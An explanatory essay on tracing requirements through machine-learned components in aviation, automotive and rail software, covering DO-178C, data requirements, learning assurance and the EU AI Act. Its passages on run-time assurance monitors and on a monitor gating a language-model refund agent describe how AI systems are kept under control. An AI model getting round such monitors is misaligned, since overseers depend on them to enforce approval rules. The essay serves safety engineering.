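The hypothetical runway system that Paul and colleagues designed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) includes a suitable requirement to trace. It has three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each with its own network for estimating heading and sideways distance. The flight management system, a conventional program, combines the estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. If all three inputs disagree for ten cycles in a row, it must announce a failure. In the table, this is the high-level requirement. The other rows are illustrative and assume twenty cycles per second:

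| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | When the aircraft's position on the runway becomes uncertain, a warning comes on within one second |
| High-level requirement | The flight management system announces a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles |
| Low-level requirement | In each cycle, if no two distances are within half a metre of each other, add 1 to a counter, and otherwise set it to 0. At 10 or more, switch the warning on |
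| Code | A few lines that update the counter and switch the warning on |
| Tests | Nine cycles of disagreement give no warning, and ten give one in the tenth cycle |

Counted in cycles, the formula for the low-level requirement is:

G(G[0,9] disagree → F[9,9] warning)

Each step down requires a decision. The study's wording doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts or how far apart the inputs must be to count as disagreeing. "All three disagree" could mean that no two match, or only that they aren't all the same. If the distances are 0, 0.1 and 5 metres, the inputs disagree under the second reading but not the first. Whoever writes the low-level requirement has to choose, and its link to the level above lets a reviewer find that choice and question it.

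Suppose a programmer also adds a line that mutes the warning below 20 knots, because it kept going off during taxi tests. Backward tracing reveals the line because no requirement justifies it, while forward tracing misses it because every requirement still has its code and tests. Developers can also find such lines by running all the tests that come from requirements and recording which code they execute. The muting line won't run if none of those tests involves a speed below 20 knots.

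The team then has to delete the line or write a requirement for it. A requirement with no parent at the level above is called a derived requirement, and developers must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Here, the assessors might point out that an aircraft can still roll off a runway at 15 knots.

In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski warns that testing each function in isolation leaves a large gap, because it doesn't check how functions affect each other. For example, the warning counter could pass all its own tests but never reach 10 in flight if another function clears the counter's memory every eight cycles.

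### Links between things that don't match

A trace link records someone's judgment that two items belong together, and that judgment can be wrong. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) contains an accidental example. It pairs English requirements with translations into FRETish, NASA's structured English. One requirement is that an aircraft should be extremely unlikely to turn more than 35 degrees away from its proper heading. The translation mistakenly replaces "more than" with "at most", so it requires that the aircraft shall, with probability at most 0.002, eventually have a heading error of at most 35 degrees.

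The inequality is reversed. An aircraft that taxied perfectly would violate the translated requirement, and one that always pointed sideways would satisfy it. A tool that checks for missing links would not catch this, because the English sentence has a formula and the formula has a parent requirement. Simulating one good run would have exposed the mistake.

The reasoning behind the links can also be incomplete. Explicate '78, a research project for the FAA, reconstructed the safety argument implied by DO-178C. One step of the argument for level D software is that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements because they comply with them, trace back to them, and are accurate and consistent. But DO-178C doesn't define "accurate", and neither it nor its supporting material explains why these properties are enough.

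### Where the chain breaks for a network

Now take a bounded-response requirement for one of the runway networks: within 0.1 seconds of receiving an image, it must output a sideways distance that is correct to within a metre. With "error" for the difference between the output and the true distance, the formula is:

G(image → F[0,0.1] (output ∧ error ≤ 1))

The deadline is easy to trace. The camera unit shrinks each image to 128 numbers, and the network passes these through three small hidden layers, using about 2,300 multiplications whatever the image shows. A short, ordinary program does this arithmetic, so engineers can write low-level requirements for it, link them to its code and time the program on the aircraft's computer.

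The network's accuracy can't be traced through such a chain. It depends on about 2,300 parameters, mostly weights, that were adjusted during training to reduce the average error over 179,327 images. Nobody wrote a requirement for the value of any particular weight. Most weights also affect the output for most images, so an engineer can't identify one group that handles shadows or another that finds the centre line.

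DO-178C requires each parameter data item, a file of numbers that affects what software does, to be correct and complete. An inspector can check every entry in a table of runway lengths against a survey, but can't do the same for a file of neural network weights because the individual weights have no correct values.

Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, because a single image executes nearly every line of the program that runs the network. The network may still contain the equivalent of the muting line, such as a tendency to mistake a long shadow for the centre line. That tendency would be spread across many weights, so a reviewer couldn't find it in any line of code.

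Industry and regulators largely agree with this diagnosis. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft aviation standard, describes machine-learned low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also warns that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

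### Requirements on the data

If nobody can write low-level requirements for a network's weights, the next best option is to write them for the training data that determines the weights. Agogino and colleagues treat training examples as instances of the required behaviour. Paul and colleagues go further and write a low-level requirement that the training data must include artificial variations of every known, non-malicious kind that could change the network's output in foreseeable conditions.

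This requirement is a derived one, so its most important link is to a hazard. The safety assessment found that small image distortions, such as noise or tilt, could make the network give a wrong position, which could make the aircraft steer off the runway. The data requirement is meant to reduce that risk, but it can only cover variations that somebody has thought of, and it constrains the training data without constraining the network's outputs.

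Data requirements work best when engineers can compare the data with a list of operating conditions. Agogino and colleagues recommend checking that every condition on the list appears in at least one requirement and that every requirement refers to at least one condition. The data should then cover the full range of each condition. In one of their examples, a network had to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line. Its success rate fell sharply after about 2 p.m. because its training images all came from 9 a.m., when the light and shadows were different. Linking the condition "operates from morning to afternoon" to the dataset would have exposed the missing afternoon images before anyone ran the simulation.

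Measured inputs, such as airspeed or altitude, are straightforward to link because each number in the data corresponds to a condition on the list. For camera images, Agogino and colleagues call traceability a known gap. No pixel corresponds to "wet runway", so people have to label the images, and any labeling errors carry over to the links.

They also suggest a way to measure whether a dataset covers a formal requirement. Take the rule that whenever the image is clear and shows a runway, the error is at most a metre:

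G((clear ∧ runway) → error ≤ 1)

For each part of the formula, a tool generates an "obligation", which describes an example that would show how that part matters. For "clear", the obligation is a run that obeys the rule but includes an error above a metre at a moment when the image isn't clear, doesn't show a runway, or both. The dataset has full coverage if every obligation has at least one example that meets it.

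The obligation for "runway" is the same as for the other part, so one blurred picture of a runway with a large error covers both, even if the dataset has no pictures without a runway. Checking for full coverage helps find conditions that a dataset leaves out completely, but a network needs far more than one example of each condition.

### Linking datasets, versions and tests

Developers also need to record the data used to train each network and the network used in each test. A record might link a requirement for accuracy at night to dataset 7, network version 31 and a test that version 31 passed.

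The version matters because the network changes before it is installed on the aircraft. After training, engineers may remove unused neurons and convert the network into code for the onboard hardware. Testing the original network on a laptop doesn't test the converted one, so Agogino and colleagues recommend repeating the performance tests after conversion.

Retraining a network disrupts traceability more than changing a conventional program does. When a programmer changes one function in a conventional program, trace links show which requirements the change could affect and which tests to repeat. But if a team adds night images to the dataset and retrains the network, nearly every weight may change. The network could perform better at night but worse at noon, so the team has to repeat every test of it. Trace links can show which results are out of date, but they can't reduce the number of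 tests to repeat.

Some researchers are trying to restore links into the network itself. In one method that Agogino and colleagues describe, engineers look for a pattern of neuron activity that corresponds to a feature in a requirement, such as a line on the left of the image. They replace the feature in the requirement with that pattern, and a verifier checks whether the pattern always leads to the required output. Of the substitutes, this comes closest to a low-level requirement. Its weakness is that a neuron pattern that matches "line on the left" in all the test images may not match it in an unusual one.

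### Learning assurance

EASA calls a process that organises traceability links "learning assurance". According to its *MLEAP Final Report*, the process adapts the principles of ordinary development assurance to learning. Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and tests becoming broader up the right. EASA's process adds a second V for learning, which makes the diagram a W.

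The W covers these steps:

1. The team writes requirements for the network, its operating conditions and its data.
2. It collects and labels the data, and splits it into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. It trains the network and checks its performance on the test set.
4. It converts the network into software or hardware for the aircraft and checks that performance hasn't dropped.
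5. It installs the result in the larger system and tests that against the original requirements.

The process can give good evidence that the network performs well on new data of the same kind. One measure is the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and its performance in use. Developers can't know performance in use beforehand, so they use performance on a test set instead. If the average error is 0.4 metres on the training images and 0.5 metres on the test images, they estimate the gap at 0.1 metres. This estimate is less reliable the less the test images resemble the runways where the aircraft will land.

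Developers need separate requirements for the error and the gap, because a network that is equally inaccurate on both sets has no gap.

### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a different approach for software that doesn't fit existing standards. In place of a long list of objectives, developers argue that their product has three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the written requirements capture what the people who need the system want.
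- Correctness: the product meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the requirements don't call for does no unacceptable harm.

Intent corresponds roughly to validation and correctness to verification. Innocuity serves the same purpose as the rule against code without a requirement, but it is less strict because it allows unrequired parts that are harmless.

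Paul and colleagues found innocuity the hardest property to argue for in a network, because nobody can identify the network's parts and decide which ones the requirements call for. They therefore start from possible harm and require the team to list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. Each one needs a requirement that addresses it, either on the network and its input filter or on a later part of the system. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, whatever it does internally.

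The list includes ordinary wrong answers as well as breakdowns, which is sensible because no network is right every time. A network can't detect all its own mistakes, so Paul and colleagues use three networks, and the ten-cycle warning deals with disagreement among them.

Paul and colleagues admit that completeness is hard to prove, and their warning illustrates the difficulty. It comes on only when the three networks disagree. If the networks learned from the same images, they may all make the same mistake, such as following a repair seam in the concrete that looks like the centre line, and no warning would come on. Networks with different training data, or a position source that doesn't use cameras, would help. Paul and colleagues present their redundancy only as a simple example.

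Tracing backwards through the published requirements also shows that one network output, the sideways distance, is an orphan. The networks output both an angle and this distance, but the system and high-level requirements mention only the angle. The omission is harmless in a research study but would be serious in a real project, because an aircraft can point exactly along the runway while rolling down its edge. Two-way links are therefore still useful for a network's inputs and outputs, even though they can't extend to its weights.

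| Substitute | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements on data | That training included the listed conditions | That the network learned to handle them |
| Links between data, version and test | Which results apply to the current network | Which behaviour a change affected |
| Learning assurance | Good performance on new data like the test set | Good performance in conditions the data lacks |
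| Overarching Properties | That the design deals with every listed failure | That the list is complete |

### Do these methods trace only the process?

A critic could still object that the new links document how a team built a network, not how the network behaves. A team could keep perfect records of its data, versions and meetings and still produce a network that estimates position incorrectly.

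The runway study provides good evidence for the objection. About a quarter of the training images for its chosen network are night images, which would satisfy a requirement that the training data include night conditions. But the network's average squared error is 15.7 on night test images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions.

However, the same figures also weaken the objection. They come from a test of behaviour that reports results separately for each operating condition, so a link from "operates at night" to the night-time result would lead a reviewer straight to the weakness. The reviewer still couldn't decide whether the network passes, because the published requirements don't set a limit on the error. Adding one would improve safety more than any further record of the process.

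Conventional aviation software also relies partly on process. Explicate '78 found that the objectives in DO-178C divide fairly cleanly into those about the software's properties and those that give confidence in the evidence for those properties. Records that nobody used the test images in training belong to the second group. Without them, a good test score might only show that the network had memorised the answers, though the records themselves don't show that it is accurate.

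For level D, the main argument in DO-178C also goes from system requirements to high-level requirements and then directly to tests of the finished program. Revision C of NASA's rules for its own software similarly requires links from requirements to design and from design to code only for classes A to C. Class D still needs links to hazards and tests. So for less critical functions, a network can have roughly the links that regulators and NASA already accept. The objection is much stronger for critical functions, where reading the code is supposed to catch errors that tests miss. Proofs about the trained network can catch some of these errors, but so far only for small networks.

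Engineers can also move the critical requirement to a component they can trace. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the learned component and hands control to a simpler, trusted backup if something goes wrong. ASTM, a standards organisation, has published a standard practice for this, F3269-21, which includes an example of timing and latency requirements. Timing is essential here, because the main requirement is a bounded response:

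G(outside limits → F[0,d] backup in control)

The monitor, the switch and the backup can all be ordinary code with a complete chain from requirement to test. This works if the monitor can detect danger without relying on the network, and if the backup can keep the system safe after it takes over. After touchdown, a backup that only brakes may be safe at walking pace but not at 100 knots in a crosswind.

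### Aviation's missing standard

ARP6983/ED-324, the planned aviation standard for machine learning, doesn't appear to be out yet. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. In August 2025, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a web page on the committee's work, lists the standard as a draft with a later target of 31 December 2026. The next meeting is listed for 7 December, so another delay wouldn't be surprising.

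The first issue is still unpublished, and its August 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment. The draft also stops at level C, so it excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. It would therefore not apply to the runway system, which is level A, or to the docking network, which learned by reinforcement. It would also exclude language models, at least those trained partly by reinforcement learning. A second issue is meant to cover reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on it for June 2027.

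The presentation describes the draft as performance-based, with system-level requirements for performance, data quality and process. It doesn't mention temporal logic. DO-178C doesn't require developers to write requirements in a formal language, but its supplement, DO-333, is for those who want to use formal methods as evidence.

In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reports that these cover supervised and unsupervised learning first, and that EASA plans to extend them later to reinforcement learning and generative AI, which would include language models. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

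The US FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) in June. It is a research report and imposes no requirements. It reviews ways to verify learned components, including run-time assurance, and recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes and more research on real-time monitoring. It focuses on functions such as flight control and collision avoidance, not language models. The project ended in September 2024, so the report doesn't cover the nearly two years of rapid progress before its publication.

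### Road vehicles and railways

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. It requires links between safety requirements and their sources, implementation and tests. It recommends formal notation as one option but doesn't require it.

It does, however, require developers to deal with deadlines. A central concept is the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism steps in. Suppose that a stuck steering motor could push a car out of its lane after 0.5 seconds. The safety mechanism then has to satisfy:

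G(fault → F[0,T] safe state)

for some T below 0.5 seconds. If detecting the fault takes up to 0.2 seconds, at most 0.3 seconds remain for the response. Engineers can write this in plain English and meet the standard, but it is a bounded-response requirement all the same.

ISO 26262 has a weakness for learned components because it starts from hazards caused by malfunctions. A network that misclassifies a pedestrian may be computing exactly what its weights determine. In the Uber crash, the software repeatedly changed its classification of what was in the road, which did not require any sensor or computer to fail.

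ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of hazard, where a system works as designed but the design, or its performance, isn't good enough. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They then try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones. Under ISO 21448, Uber would have had to show how its car dealt with jaywalkers, a hazard its operators knew about. The scenarios are sequences of events, so developers can check temporal formulas on them, though the standard doesn't require temporal logic.

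ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects both standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for AI components and their datasets, and an evidence-backed argument that the result is safe enough. This approach resembles learning assurance more than the DO-178C chain, and it doesn't require temporal logic either. The standard applies to safety-related AI in vehicles, so a language model that took part in driving decisions could fall within its scope, but a car company's customer-service agent would not.

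The European standard for railway software is EN 50716, published in 2023. A draft amendment followed in 2026, but it doesn't bind suppliers, who still have to meet the adopted text. The railway industry has used formal methods for an unusually long time. EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced, highly recommended them for specifying the most safety-critical software, though developers could choose other techniques. Formal methods suit signalling, where a rule such as "never two trains on one section of track" has clear propositions. They are less helpful for a camera used to detect people on the line.

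### Documentation and logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a law rather than a technical standard, and it covers much more than vehicles. Its main documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, the provider must document its purpose, version, design, training data and test results, and include dated and signed test reports. These documents contain most of the information needed to trace a requirement to a dataset, version and test, although the Act doesn't require a link for every requirement.

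The system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. In temporal logic terms, the Act requires a trace but does not require a formula. It names purposes the logs must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but leaves most of their contents open. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the logs must include the start and end time of each use.

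A log could therefore meet a narrow reading of the Act and still be useless for checking a particular rule, as the agent recordings without approvals were. If a rule requires a person to review each rejection of a job applicant within three days, the log needs entries for the rejection and the review, an identifier that connects them, and reliable times for both.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

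For aircraft, cars and trains, the Act requires EU lawmakers and regulators to take its high-risk requirements into account in each sector's rules, rather than applying those requirements directly. EASA's proposal is an example.

The Act applies to language models in two ways, neither of which involves formally specified requirements. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation on training and testing, with some exceptions for open models and a longer transition for models already on the market. A system built on a language model is also high-risk if it is used for a high-risk purpose, so a recruitment agent may need logs even if a customer-service chatbot built on the same model does not.

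An agent that only issues refunds for a shop would probably not count as high-risk, and none of the aviation, road or rail standards applies to it. Its operator can still build a trace voluntarily, and with a monitor the chain is nearly as complete as for conventional software. The English rule requiring approval before a refund links to the formula (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund, the formula to a version of the monitor, and the monitor to tests such as "refund" and "approve, refund". Each decision in the log links back to the rule behind it. For this rule, the chain can leave out the language model's weights as long as every refund has to pass through the monitor. If the provider replaces the model, the operator can keep the monitor's test results and repeat only the tests of how well the agent serves its customers.
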